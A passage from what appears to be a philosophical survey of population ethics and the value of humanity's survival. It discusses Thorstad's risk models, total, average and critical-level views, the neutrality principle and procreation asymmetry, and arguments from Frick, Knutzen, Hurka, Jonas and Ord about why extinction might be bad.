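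We have to change the model to get large values again. Suppose later centuries are much better than this one, so that the hundredth is worth 10,000 times as much. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5*v*, but if the risk is 0.2 per cent, the same proportional cut is worth nearly 50,000*v*. If we could cut a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century for ever, we would expect to gain only five-ninths of a century.

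The large estimates are most plausible if risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and we reduce it by a tenth in this century. If the danger lasts two centuries, the reduction is worth 16*v* if the later risk is 0.1 per cent a century, and 160*v* if it is 0.01 per cent. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the reduction is worth only about 0.1*v* for either later risk. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of dying this weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend a lot on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might do better to enjoy the time she has.

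Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its powers, which would lower the risk. Thorstad thinks their account lacks detail. He points out that new technology is supposed to be the source of the present danger, and that later technology will probably be even more powerful.

Someone can accept all these criticisms and still arrive at a large number, because we don't know what the later risk will be. If you think there is only a 1 per cent chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century after this one, then surviving this century has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a future worth about a million centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent would be worth about 200*v* from that chance alone. Thorstad needs to say either that 1 per cent is far too generous or that we should not let small chances of enormous gains dominate our decisions.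 Many people find the second reply plausible, but it is a claim about how to act under uncertainty and leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

Thorstad also doubts that future populations will come close to the size the planet could support. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. If each lived 100 years, they would still have six to nine times as many years of life as 8 billion people killed in a catastrophe would lose.

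This projection would also undermine Parfit's comparison. If the survivors of the 99 per cent war went on having 1.66 children per woman, they would never rebuild the population, so the war would also prevent about 99 per cent of later births. Killing the last 1 per cent would then add very little to the loss. Parfit's answer therefore depends on the population recovering. It might, since people in a devastated world could want many more children than people do now, and nobody can forecast fertility centuries ahead. Emulations could also multiply without anyone giving birth.

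### Is a bigger total always better?

On the total view, two trillion people with a lifetime welfare of 1 each are a better outcome than ten billion people with a lifetime welfare of 100 each, because their welfare adds up to two trillion rather than one trillion. More generally, the view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. He imagined these people never suffering but having only muzak and potatoes. If the total view is right, we should prefer a long enough future of this kind to a shorter one full of love, discovery and art.

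Some defenders of the total view accept the conclusion. They say that we can't imagine trillions of people, and that we picture lives barely worth living as worse than they are. By definition, those lives are good for the people who live them.

Others revise how they measure welfare. Mogensen describes a version of the total view, recently discussed by Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel, that gives each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as understanding and friendship and one for lower pleasures. We add up each kind separately and compare the totals for lower pleasures only if the totals for higher goods are tied. One life at (100, 0) then outranks any number of lives at (0, 1). A drawback of the simplest version is that a life at (0.001, 0) also outranks any number of lives at (0, 1,000), so even a tiny amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of lower pleasure. Nebel adjusts the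 ranking to avoid some objections of this kind.

The repugnant conclusion is less useful to an equivalence theorist. It may show that no number of drab lives can outweigh excellent ones, but it doesn't show that adding excellent lives makes no difference.

Critics also say that the total view treats people as containers of value. If what matters is the amount of welfare in the world, people seem to matter only because they hold it, and we could replace one person with another without loss. Suppose a woman dies painlessly with forty good years ahead of her, and her death leads to the birth of someone who has forty equally good years. The total is the same, but most of us think something terrible has happened to her.

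Defenders of the total view can say that welfare matters only because it is good for the people who have it, and that we add it up so as to leave nobody out. They can also say that killing the woman would be wrong even if the two outcomes were equally good, because the total view ranks outcomes and doesn't determine what we may do to people. But they must still accept that replacing her makes the world no worse. If that is hard to believe, combining welfare differently won't help much, because we would still consider only how much welfare there is and how it is spread, not who has it.

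### Averages and critical levels

There are two well-known ways to avoid the repugnant conclusion while keeping a single scale of welfare. On the *average view*, the better outcome is the one with the higher welfare per person:

$$\frac{1}{N(x)}\sum_{i=1}^{N(x)} u_i(x)$$

On the *critical-level view*, we subtract a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N(x)} \bigl(u_i(x)-c\bigr)$$

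A new life then makes the outcome better only if its welfare is above *c*. If *c* is zero, this is the total view.

Suppose only ten people have ever lived, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, and humanity could either end with them or continue for one more generation of ten people. Let the critical level be 5.

| What happens next | Total | Average | Critical-level sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100 | 10 | 50 |
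| Ten more people at 4 | 140 | 7 | 40 |
| Ten more people at 7 | 170 | 8.5 | 70 |
| Ten more people at 12 | 220 | 11 | 120 |

All three views favour survival if the new people have 12. If they have 7, extinction is better on the average view. If they have 4, it is better on both the average and critical-level views, even though all the new people would have lives worth living.

The average view also makes the number of future people matter much less. If 10^16 people with a welfare of 12 each followed the original ten, the average would rise only from 10 to just under 12. Extinction would be worse than that future, but not astronomically worse. The average also has to include everyone who has ever lived and any beings elsewhere in the universe, so the value of our future could depend on how happy they are. The view's strangest implications arise when most lives are bad. If ten people have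 lives at −10, adding ten more at −8 raises the average to −9. In a similar case from Parfit, sadistic tyrants promise to make the next generation suffer slightly less, and the average view implies that it would be better to have those children.

The critical-level view avoids that result, since adding a life below zero could never make an outcome better. But with a critical level of 5, twenty new people at 4 would lower the sum by 20, while one new person at −10 would lower it by only 15. So on this view, it would be better to add one wretched life than twenty lives worth living. Lowering *c* could reduce this problem, but then a large enough population just above *c* would bring back something close to the repugnant conclusion.

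If future lives are likely to be very good, people who hold the critical-level view can agree with Parfit, and the loss can still be astronomical. They would disagree with him about a future of many modest lives or, as Mogensen points out, one made up mostly of emulated copies that last only minutes or hours.

### A longer future or a better one?

Because so much depends on how good future lives are, we might do more good by improving the future than by making humanity more likely to survive. William MacAskill argues for this in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, some co-written with Fin Moorhouse. He multiplies humanity's chance of surviving by the value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is zero and the best future we could feasibly achieve is one.

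Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 per cent of what we could. If the best possible future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the chance of survival alone, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Nobody knows how to make the future perfect, but going from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk of extinction.

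MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a free and prosperous society could miss most of the value available to it through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. The 10 per cent figure may therefore not be too gloomy, even for a world that has avoided disaster. Their argument is easiest to accept on something like the total view, on which a civilisation that creates only a tenth of the good lives it could create achieves only a tenth of the possible value. Someone who thinks that a few trillion flourishing people would be nearly as good as 10^36 would say that a merely decent future achieves most of the possible value, and that survival matters most.

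It also matters whether improvements last. Extinction is permanent, whereas a good constitution or a kinder set of values may disappear within a few generations. MacAskill replies that advanced AI could allow people to preserve institutions and values for a very long time. In Thorstad's simple model with a risk of 20 per cent a century, making every century 10 per cent better would be worth 0.4*v*, compared with 0.1*v* for cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the improvement lasted only for this century, it would be worth 0.08*v*.

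## If creating happy people is neutral, can extinction still be bad?

According to the *principle of neutrality*, adding a life worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Anyone who accepts this can disregard the total view's enormous estimates of the value that extinction would destroy. The principle turns Narveson's slogan about making happy people into a claim about how outcomes compare. It fits the equivalence view less well than it seems to.

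### Why do people accept neutrality?

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, finds the principle in how we think about road safety. If a safer junction saves a young woman's life, she may have children, who may have children too. In time, her descendants' combined wellbeing will far exceed what she gained by surviving. Yet economists routinely leave these descendants out when they value road safety.

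According to Broome, we are indifferent to adding new people because we care about people's lives going well and have no separate interest in there being more people. A shortage of resources can't explain this indifference. If it did, we should be just as indifferent to keeping existing people alive, and we spend a great deal on that.

Beard and Kaczmarek suggest instead that we ignore descendants because we have no idea how their lives will go. We do count the unborn when we can predict our effects on them, as with research to spare future people from disabilities. A defender of neutrality can accept much of this, because the principle is only about whether to add people. It allows us to care about how well life goes for people who will exist anyway.

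Hardly anyone is neutral about adding miserable people. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would bring Zeke into existence for sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it is clearly wrong. Suppose another button would create Eve, whose life would be entirely happy. If we don't press it, Eve will never exist to complain. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse but adding a happy one does not make it better.

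It is surprisingly hard to justify both halves. McMahan pointed out that Narveson's theory supports only one of them. If being conceived can't benefit or harm anyone, then it can't harm Zeke. Narveson could justify both by saying that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody who exists. Zeke would then have a complaint and Eve would not. But if existing can be worse for Zeke than never existing, this raises the question of why it couldn't be better for Eve.

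McMahan has since argued that the two cases should be judged alike. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees with him that Zeke and Eve both matter and that both have something at stake. But on her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. Zeke's loss therefore counts, because he exists in the world where it occurs, while Eve's does not, because it occurs only in a world without her. This comes close to restating the asymmetry, so it may not persuade anyone who already doubts it. But it shows that someone can hold the asymmetry without thinking that possible people don't matter.

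### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

Some philosophers have argued that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. Richard Sikora did so in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1978), a collection he edited with Brian Barry. In *Person-affecting moralities*, Holtug (2004) imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children, when they would be equally happy either way. Among the billions of people who might descend from them, a few would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, and, in Holtug's words, "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing," so it would be better to let humanity end.

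Suppose a million people would follow. Of these, 999,000 would have a lifetime welfare of 8, and the other 1,000 would have −5. On the total view, the existence of all million adds 7,987,000. On Holtug's reading of the asymmetry, we count only the 1,000 bad lives, so the existence of the million makes the world worse by 5,000. Their existence would still make the world worse if only one of them were miserable.

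Holtug offers this as an objection to the asymmetry. Knutsson endorses the philosopher Christopher Meacham's reply that the example brings in irrelevant intuitions. We may recoil from extinction because we value species, cultures, traditions and knowledge, but the asymmetry concerns none of these. This is a fair point about why we recoil, but it doesn't address Holtug's reasoning. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, argues that the reasoning is faulty because it rests on a mistaken view of what neutrality would have to be.

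### Neutral cannot mean equally good

Mogensen's argument adapts one of Broome's. Suppose that one person, Anna, exists and that a second, Ben, may or may not come to exist. The numbers are their lifetime welfare.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben never exists | 5 | absent |
| Ben has a good life | 5 | 5 |
| Ben has a slightly better life | 5 | 6 |

If "neutral" means "equally good", then (5, 5) and (5, 6) are each exactly as good as (5, absent), so they must be exactly as good as each other. But (5, 6) must be better than (5, 5), because both contain the same two people and (5, 6) is better for Ben and no worse for Anna.

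Someone who accepts neutrality therefore has to say that adding Ben makes things neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Broome compares this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either stay with his mother, who badly needs him, or leave to fight for the Free French. Perhaps neither choice is better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, an offer of slightly better army boots would be enough to mean he should enlist. Philosophers call such options incommensurate. If (5, absent) is incommensurate with both (5, 5) and (5, 6), nothing follows about how those two compare with each other, so the problem disappears.

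### How a neutral addition cancels a loss

Broome's next example, a version of a puzzle from Parfit, makes trouble for this second reading as well.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben never exists | 5 | absent |
| Ben has a life barely worth living | 5 | 1 |
| Anna and Ben have equal lives | 4 | 4 |

Most people would agree that (4, 4) is better than (5, 1). The same two people exist in both, but (4, 4) has more total welfare and distributes it equally. The principle of neutrality implies that (5, 1) is not worse than (5, absent). So (4, 4) can't be worse than (5, absent) either, since it is better than (5, 1).

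But going from (5, absent) to (4, 4) changes only two things. Anna loses a unit of welfare, which is bad, and Ben comes into existence with a life worth living, which is supposed to be neutral. The overall change should therefore be bad, but it isn't. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it also neutralises other things, such as Anna's loss.

The philosopher Johann Frick gave the name *decomposition principle* to the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Anyone who accepts neutrality and also thinks that (4, 4) is better than (5, 1) has to reject this principle, even though it sounds almost like arithmetic. Broome keeps the principle and gives up neutrality. Frick, at least in his earlier work, did the reverse, as have others.

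Holtug's argument relies on the decomposition principle too. He adds the miserable lives, which are bad, to the happy lives, which are neutral, and concludes that the whole future is bad. People who accept the asymmetry also accept neutrality, so they already have a reason to reject that inference. The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show that extinction would be better.

Mogensen also gives a direct counterexample, in which Anna first lives alone at welfare level 5. Adding Ben and Clara at 1 each is neutral, so (5, 1, 1) is not worse than Anna living alone. If Ben then drops to −1 and Clara rises to 5, Clara gains four units and Ben loses two, so (5, −1, 5) is plausibly better than (5, 1, 1). Therefore (5, −1, 5) is not worse than Anna living alone, even though it adds someone whose life is not worth living.

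The same reasoning applies to the million people. By neutrality, an imagined future in which they all have a welfare of 1 is no worse than extinction. If their actual future, which has a much higher total welfare, is better than the imagined one, it is also no worse than extinction.

Someone who accepts the asymmetry because they think suffering is especially urgent may reject this last step. They might prefer a million drab lives to 999,000 good ones and 1,000 wretched ones, and (5, 1, 1) to (5, −1, 5). The direct counterexample won't persuade them. They may still conclude that extinction is better, but that conclusion would depend on a further belief, one that isn't part of the asymmetry, about how much happiness it takes to make up for misery.

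### Gains disappear too

So far, greedy neutrality has helped the opponents of extinction, but it works in both directions. Mogensen shows this by changing the numbers slightly.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben never exists | 5 | absent |
| Anna gains and Ben has a life barely worth living | 6 | 1 |
| Anna and Ben have equal lives | 5 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that (5, 5) is not better than (5, absent). But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), since the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, absent), even though Anna is better off in (6, 1) and Ben is glad to be alive. If it were, (5, 5) would also be better than (5, absent), which contradicts neutrality.

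Let Anna stand for everyone now living and Ben for everyone still to come. Scheffler and Handfield both think that having successors makes our own lives go better. They may be right, but on this reasoning the benefit to us may not make survival better than extinction overall. The same is true of any other value we might find in humanity's survival. Mogensen concludes that people who accept the asymmetry may have trouble arguing that survival is desirable, even if they expect every future life to be well worth living.

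The equivalence view also has a problem. In the table, Anna has 6 if Ben exists and 5 if he doesn't. Suppose she loses that one unit in the catastrophe that prevents his birth. This extinction harms Anna and benefits nobody, but by the same reasoning it isn't worse than survival. If the absence of future people is neutral in the greedy way, it may cancel out some or all of the badness of the deaths and suffering. An equivalence theorist can still say that the catastrophe is terrible in one respect and that causing it would be an atrocity, but she can't be sure that it makes the world worse.

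Broome reaches a similar result about global warming. He expects it to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people are ever born, if only because the dead leave no descendants and mass migration affects birth rates. The more two outcomes differ in population, the more likely they are to be incommensurate. So someone who accepts neutrality should probably conclude that global warming is neither good nor bad overall. Broome finds this absurd, so he gives up the principle. Few events could change the number of future people more than extinction would, so if neutrality ever keeps a deadly event from being bad overall, it should do so for extinction.

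Broome allows that the neutral range might have an upper limit, so that adding extremely good lives would make the world better. A future full of such lives could then be better than extinction. But this view makes an exception for the very best lives to the asymmetry's claim that creating happy people is neutral, so anyone who holds it has to explain why the claim still applies to other happy lives.

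### Can betterness depend on the options?

In his more recent work, Frick tries to keep neutrality without the greed. On his revised view, as Mogensen describes it, whether one outcome is better than another can depend on what else is available. The outcomes in the earlier example were (5, absent), (5, 1) and (4, 4). If only (5, absent) and (5, 1) are available, adding Ben makes things no worse. If only (5, 1) and (4, 4) are available, (4, 4) is better. But if all three are available, (5, 1) is worse than (5, absent), because it would be unjust to create Ben with a welfare of 1 when he could have had 4. Broome's argument assumed that (5, 1) is no worse than (5, absent) whatever else is available. Because Frick rejects that assumption, he can say that (4, 4) is worse than (5, absent) when those are the only two options, so Anna's loss still counts.

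Roberts similarly holds that adding happy people is neutral only if no available outcome would be better for them. So parents who could easily give a child a good life, but instead give him one that is barely worth living, haven't done something neutral. This seems right to most people, whatever they think about population ethics.

Mogensen objects that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them. If (5, absent) and (4, 4) are two ways nature might turn out, there are no options, and it is unclear how Frick can block Broome's reasoning. It would be odd if (4, 4) were no worse than (5, absent) when it happened by chance, but worse when somebody could choose between them. Frick says that (4, 4) is worse because everyone in it is worse off than everyone in (5, absent), and that is true whether or not anyone has a choice. The objection matters for extinction because nature could cause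 it. On a view like Frick's, how bad it would be for an asteroid to wipe us out might depend on whether we could have deflected it.

If Frick can meet this objection, his approach might rescue gains as well as losses. With only (5, absent) and (6, 1) available, he could presumably say that (6, 1) is better because Anna benefits, so survival could again be better because of what it does for people now living. But if neutral additions no longer swallow up bad things, he can't use greed to answer Holtug. He needs some other explanation of why a few miserable lives don't make a mostly happy future worse than none. (Frick also thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which would give him a separate reason to want it to survive.)

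### Do possible people have claims after all?

Beard and Kaczmarek question the idea behind neutrality, that someone who never exists has nothing to complain about. They rely on a distinction Parfit drew in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, a paper published after his death in 2017. Parfit granted that existing may not be *better for* a person than never existing, but held that it can still be *good for* them. He proposed that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have.

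Parfit's paper opens with a choice like the sterilising pill. Everyone can live for a thousand years, but only by becoming infertile, and everyone accepts. Nobody is worse off than they would have been, and human history ends when they die. On Parfit's principle, this outcome could still be worse in one way, because a continuing human history might have benefited people far more.

Beard and Kaczmarek use the principle against contractualists such as Finneron-Burns, who think that only burdens can ground an objection. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that avoiding burdens is at most half of what matters to our interests, since we also have an interest in receiving benefits. On their view, Eve's reasons come from the world in which she exists and is glad of it, rather than from a world without her, just as Zeke's come from the world in which he exists and regrets it. If we refuse to create Eve, we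 fail to do something that would have been good for her, and they think we may owe her a justification.

One objection is that this would make almost everything we do wrong, because almost any act prevents some possible people from existing, and each of them could complain. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to exist need not be as strong as claims to be better off. We could give priority to people who exist anyway, even when the possible people would receive much larger benefits.

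How bad extinction would be depends on how strong that priority is. If any claim of an existing person outweighs all claims to exist, possible people's claims matter for little more than breaking ties. If a claim to exist has a thousandth of the weight of an existing person's claim, and we add claims up, then 10^16 possible people would count for as much as ten trillion existing ones, or 1,250 times the present population. Contractualists would instead have to compare one possible person's claim with one existing person's. Beard and Kaczmarek don't say how strong the priority is, and they accept that their arguments wouldn't force a contractualist to agree with them.

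Roberts can accept nearly all of this too. She thinks that existing can benefit a happy person, and can even be better for her than never existing. She disagrees about whether the benefit Eve misses counts against a world where Eve never exists. If it does, the asymmetry's claim that creating happy people is neutral is false. If it doesn't, Eve's absence doesn't make that world worse, even if she matters as much as anyone.

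### The price of giving neutrality up

Broome rejects neutrality, but he is uncomfortable doing so. He thinks there can be at most one neutral level of welfare, much as on the critical-level view. According to *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, he puts this level somewhere above zero and treats its exact position as vague.

Giving up neutrality also affects decisions that have nothing to do with extinction. A change in taxes, schools or pensions may slightly raise or lower the number of births, and the difference will probably persist for generations. If those lives count, they may matter more than anything the policy was meant to achieve. Broome accepts that we would have to predict these effects and put a value on them, and that at present we don't know how. He also accepts that we can't assume global warming is bad just because it will kill millions of people, since its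 effect on population might outweigh those deaths.

Thornley suggests a way to keep part of what made neutrality attractive. Perhaps it was really about what we are required to do, rather than which outcomes are better. We can think that a couple who decide not to have a child do nothing wrong, even if having one would have made the world better. Thornley's principle is that, other things being equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. If that is right, extinction might be a very great loss when it results from everyone freely choosing to have no children, even though nobody had a duty to prevent it.

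## Does humanity have a value beyond the welfare of its members?

People who want a dying language to survive usually think the language itself is worth keeping, regardless of how happy its future speakers will be. Several philosophers believe something similar about humanity, or believe that the world would lose something other than happiness if humanity ended. Such views attract people who think creating happy lives is neutral but still want humanity to last, although greedy neutrality could cancel these other goods too.

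### Preserving humanity without multiplying people

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. He points to our unique capacities for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history.

Different values call for different responses. If relieving pain is good, we have reason to relieve as much of it as we can. But someone who appreciates a great painting wants to look after it, and need not want the world to contain as many great paintings as possible. Frick thinks we should respond to humanity's value as we do to the painting's, by caring about its survival. He limits this response to things that can last if we take care of them, so it doesn't apply to a concert, which we can appreciate fully and still allow to end.

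Suppose a trillion equally happy people could live all at once or spread over thousands of generations. On the total view the two histories are equally good, but many people would prefer the longer one. Handfield would not, since he saw no reason to favour a small population that lasts longer. Frick can explain the preference for the longer history, and also why people who want humanity to last don't want it to be as large as possible at any one time. He doesn't say how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are.

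Finneron-Burns objects that Frick conflates individual humans with humanity as a whole. We can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but because humans die, humanity survives only if new people replace them, just as a forest survives only if new trees replace the old ones. If the value belongs to individual humans, and respecting it doesn't commit us to creating more of them, then we could respect it fully while letting humanity die out. Frick told her that he doesn't intend this. If the value belongs to humanity as a whole, he has to say how many people humanity needs to survive.

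Frick can accept most of this. Wanting humanity to last still doesn't mean wanting it to grow, just as a forester can replace dying trees without wanting the forest to cover the whole country. But Frick must then accept that we have reason to create people for the sake of something other than those people, and many parents would dislike the idea that their child was a replacement for someone who died.

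It is also unclear what has to survive. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. She suspects most of us would ask what the point was. Frick himself imagines successive generations that don't know anyone came before them. He says the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. So he seems to want to preserve a shared history as well as the species.

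### Is humanity fit to be conserved?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more general attitude of this kind, which he called conservatism. It is a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something better. A conservative in this sense would refuse to destroy a Fra Angelico in exchange for a slightly finer painting. Cohen distinguished valuing a thing because of its relationship to you, like your grandmother's ring, from valuing a particular thing for the value it has in itself.

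Scheffler draws a similar distinction in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). Some of our reasons to care about future generations come from our attachment to humanity. On Fanciullo's reading in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), others come from the value of humanity itself. These are reasons to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions that allow people to flourish.

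Cohen thought conservatism was incompatible with always aiming for the best outcome, because a conservative sometimes turns down an improvement. Mogensen replies that we could rank histories of the world so that the survival of valuable things counts in a history's favour. A conservative could then say that extinction makes the world worse, not just that we ought to prevent it.

Mogensen's deeper doubt is whether humanity deserves to be conserved. Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, which excludes unjust social arrangements even if they have some good features. Humans have remarkable abilities, but they are also capable of profound evil and of ignoring it in others. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended, because the species had lost its worthy status. Mogensen reads Nozick as denying that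 we should value humanity as we might value the Grand Canyon.

One reply is that individuals commit crimes, not species. The people murdered in the Holocaust were human too, as were those who hid them, and it is hard to see why the murderers' actions should determine the others' worth. This reply weakens the idea that humanity has forfeited its value through guilt, but it does less to answer the worry that humanity may do more harm than good, because harm matters regardless of who is to blame.

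Conservatives who also value other species have a particular reason to worry. Mogensen cites research finding that extinction rates for mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians over the past 500 years are at least as high as those that caused the five great mass extinctions. If these rates continued, the losses could match those of a mass extinction in as little as three centuries. A conservative wants to keep the species that already exist, so she can take little comfort in the possibility that new ones may eventually replace them, much as today's tropical rainforests arose after the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

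Conservatism does little to answer the objection that humanity's future contains too much suffering. Mogensen argues that if the future would be so bad that the total view favoured extinction, this would be strong evidence that humanity wasn't valuable on the whole. A conservative could answer that a thing may be worth keeping even if its burdens outweigh its benefits, as people sometimes say of a cathedral or an old family business. This is harder to believe when the burden is lives not worth living rather than money.

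### An unfinished story

Frick and the conservatives both want to keep something we already have. In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave a different reason for wanting humanity to continue. He didn't think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, but he felt it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it was exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were unfinished. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference and didn't expect it to persuade anyone else.

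Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn Bennett's feeling into a reason others could share. He points out that our species is about 300,000 years old but began farming only around 12,000 years ago. Our ancestors took roughly a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, whereas relativity and quantum mechanics are each about a century old. If humanity ended now, it would seem to have stopped in the middle of something.

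Knutzen distinguishes the value of keeping a cultural activity going (*perpetuation-value*) from the value of getting closer to its goal (*progress-value*). He assumes that art has no overall goal, so we can want people to go on making it but can't want them to finish. Science aims to understand nature systematically, and we can get closer to that goal even if we never reach it. Extinction would be bad in one way because it would interrupt projects like this. This is true only if the goal is worth reaching, since having started a worthless task is no reason to complete it.

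Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for people to find a single theory of all the physical forces, or to learn how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if these discoveries made nobody's life better. He asks us to compare a long future in which culture achieves little with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the longer future contains more welfare. If it can be reasonable to choose the shorter one, then reaching that potential has value beyond the welfare it brings.

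He compares our part in science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. A runner who dies after passing on the baton still shares in her team's victory. But he doesn't think a share of the credit should be our main reason for wanting humanity to succeed.

Knutzen also raises an objection to his own view. Suppose people could arrange lights across the Earth in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody would ever see it or benefit from it in any other way. Making the pattern would be pointless, and scientific progress that benefits nobody may seem pointless for the same reason. He answers that science is organised around a real value, and that people can take part in it and care about where it is going. This is a fair answer as far as it goes, because somebody would at least understand the final theory, while nobody would see the lights. It will not persuade someone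 who thinks that understanding matters only when it improves a life. Knutzen has some sympathy with the worry, but he replies that calling such progress pointless assumes that only welfare matters, which his view denies.

If Knutzen is right, he also has an answer to Lenman, who saw no obvious impersonal reason for extinction to come later rather than sooner. Every history has a last generation, but some last generations will have got much further with humanity's projects than others. This reason to prefer later extinction would no longer apply if humanity completed its important projects and took on no new ones, and it wouldn't have applied to people who had never started any. Knutzen accepts both limits because he thinks extinction can be bad for several reasons at once.

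### What do we owe to people who made sacrifices?

Many of those who worked on humanity's unfinished projects are dead, and some of them gave up a great deal. Kaczmarek and Beard claim that extinction would wrong them, because their sacrifices are worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. This reason to continue humanity is based on what we owe to actual people, so it doesn't require possible people to have any claim to be born.

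Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022) that it is unclear what it takes for a sacrifice to achieve its benefits. If a woman dies fighting an invasion so that her grandchildren can grow up free, and they do, she seems to have achieved what she died for. It is hard to see how people could undo this by choosing to have no children five centuries later. Extinction would spoil her sacrifice only if she died for all future generations, however distant.

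Finneron-Burns also criticizes Kaczmarek and Beard for assuming, without enough support, that existing is an important benefit to the people who come to exist. If it isn't, the people who are never born miss no benefit that the woman's death could have given them. Many people who accept neutrality reject that assumption, so their argument may not help those who most need an alternative to counting happy lives.

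It is also doubtful that a sacrifice can bind later people simply because someone made it. Soldiers have died so that their king's descendants could rule forever, and we don't owe it to them to restore the monarchy. Kaczmarek and Beard can reply that humanity's survival is a better cause than a dynasty's. But then we need to know what makes it a good cause, and the sacrifice can only add to a reason we already had. It could still add something, because if two projects are equally worthwhile and people we admire died for one, it isn't silly to think we should finish that one.

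### Could achievement favour an earlier end?

Sidgwick used the term "ideal goods" for the achievements in science, the arts and morality that Parfit mentioned. Parfit expected people who care about these goods to say that the highest achievements matter most and would come in future centuries. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that permanently removes everyone's ability to reason, so that people live on without science or art. Anyone who cares only about the ideal goods should think this is no better than extinction.

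*Perfectionism* is the view that excellence in pursuits such as art, science, politics or sport is good in itself. In the philosopher Thomas Hurka's version, the good consists in developing the capacities central to human nature to a high degree. This good is separate from welfare, and a person might sacrifice one for the other. In the *Iliad*, for example, Achilles can go home to a long and contented life or stay at Troy to win glory and die young.

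Whether perfectionists should want humanity to survive may depend on how they combine people's achievements. Adding them up seems to favor survival, because more people could never lower the total. A person can achieve very little, but arguably cannot develop their capacities to a negative degree. Hurka thinks it is implausible to add up achievements in this way, and that something closer to an average is better. Mogensen illustrates this with the career of Francis Ford Coppola, who made *The Godfather*, its first sequel, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* between 1972 and 1979. His later films were achievements by ordinary standards, but his career might have been more impressive if he had retired in 1980.

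Suppose ten generations each reach an achievement level of 10, and the next ten, who are comfortable and unambitious, each reach only 6. Total achievement rises from 100 to 160, but the average falls from 10 to 8. If the average is what matters, it would have been better for humanity to end after the tenth generation, even if everyone who came later was happy.

We have some reason to expect the value of new achievements to decline. Hurka suggests that the first person to climb a mountain or prove a theorem achieves the most, and that each repetition is worth less until further repetitions are worth nothing. Unless there are enough new things to do, a long-lived humanity will eventually have only repetitions left.

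Parfit's remark that the highest achievements matter most suggests another way to compare histories, by looking only at the greatest thing anyone ever does. Later mediocrity then couldn't make a history worse, and there would always be some chance of a new Bach. But no one except the very best would count. Averaging has a different problem, since it implies that the world might have been better if Bach's less gifted neighbours had never been born. The Coppola example doesn't make this easier to accept, because we judge his career as a single achievement, and it isn't clear that the whole of human history is one.

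Hurka's view is also difficult to apply over very long periods, because human nature may change. In *The Time Machine*, H. G. Wells describes the Eloi, small and childlike people who live in the year 802,701. If natural selection has removed the higher faculties from their nature, then lacking those faculties is not a failure to develop their nature. Hurka's view therefore seems to imply that there is nothing to regret in what humanity has become, which is hard to believe and seems contrary to what attracts people to perfectionism.

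### The only known moral agents

A *moral agent* is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humans' first responsibility is to make sure that moral agents continue to exist, because, as far as we know, only humans can take responsibility for anything. He thought they owed this to the idea of humanity, not to particular future people, who have no right to be born. One person may have a right to end her own life, but Jonas thought that humanity had no right to end its own, even if everyone agreed.

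Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice* (2020). Humans are the only beings we know of that can examine the world and decide to do what is best. If we fail, what he calls an "upward force" will vanish from the world. He thinks this would give our survival cosmic significance if we are alone in the universe.

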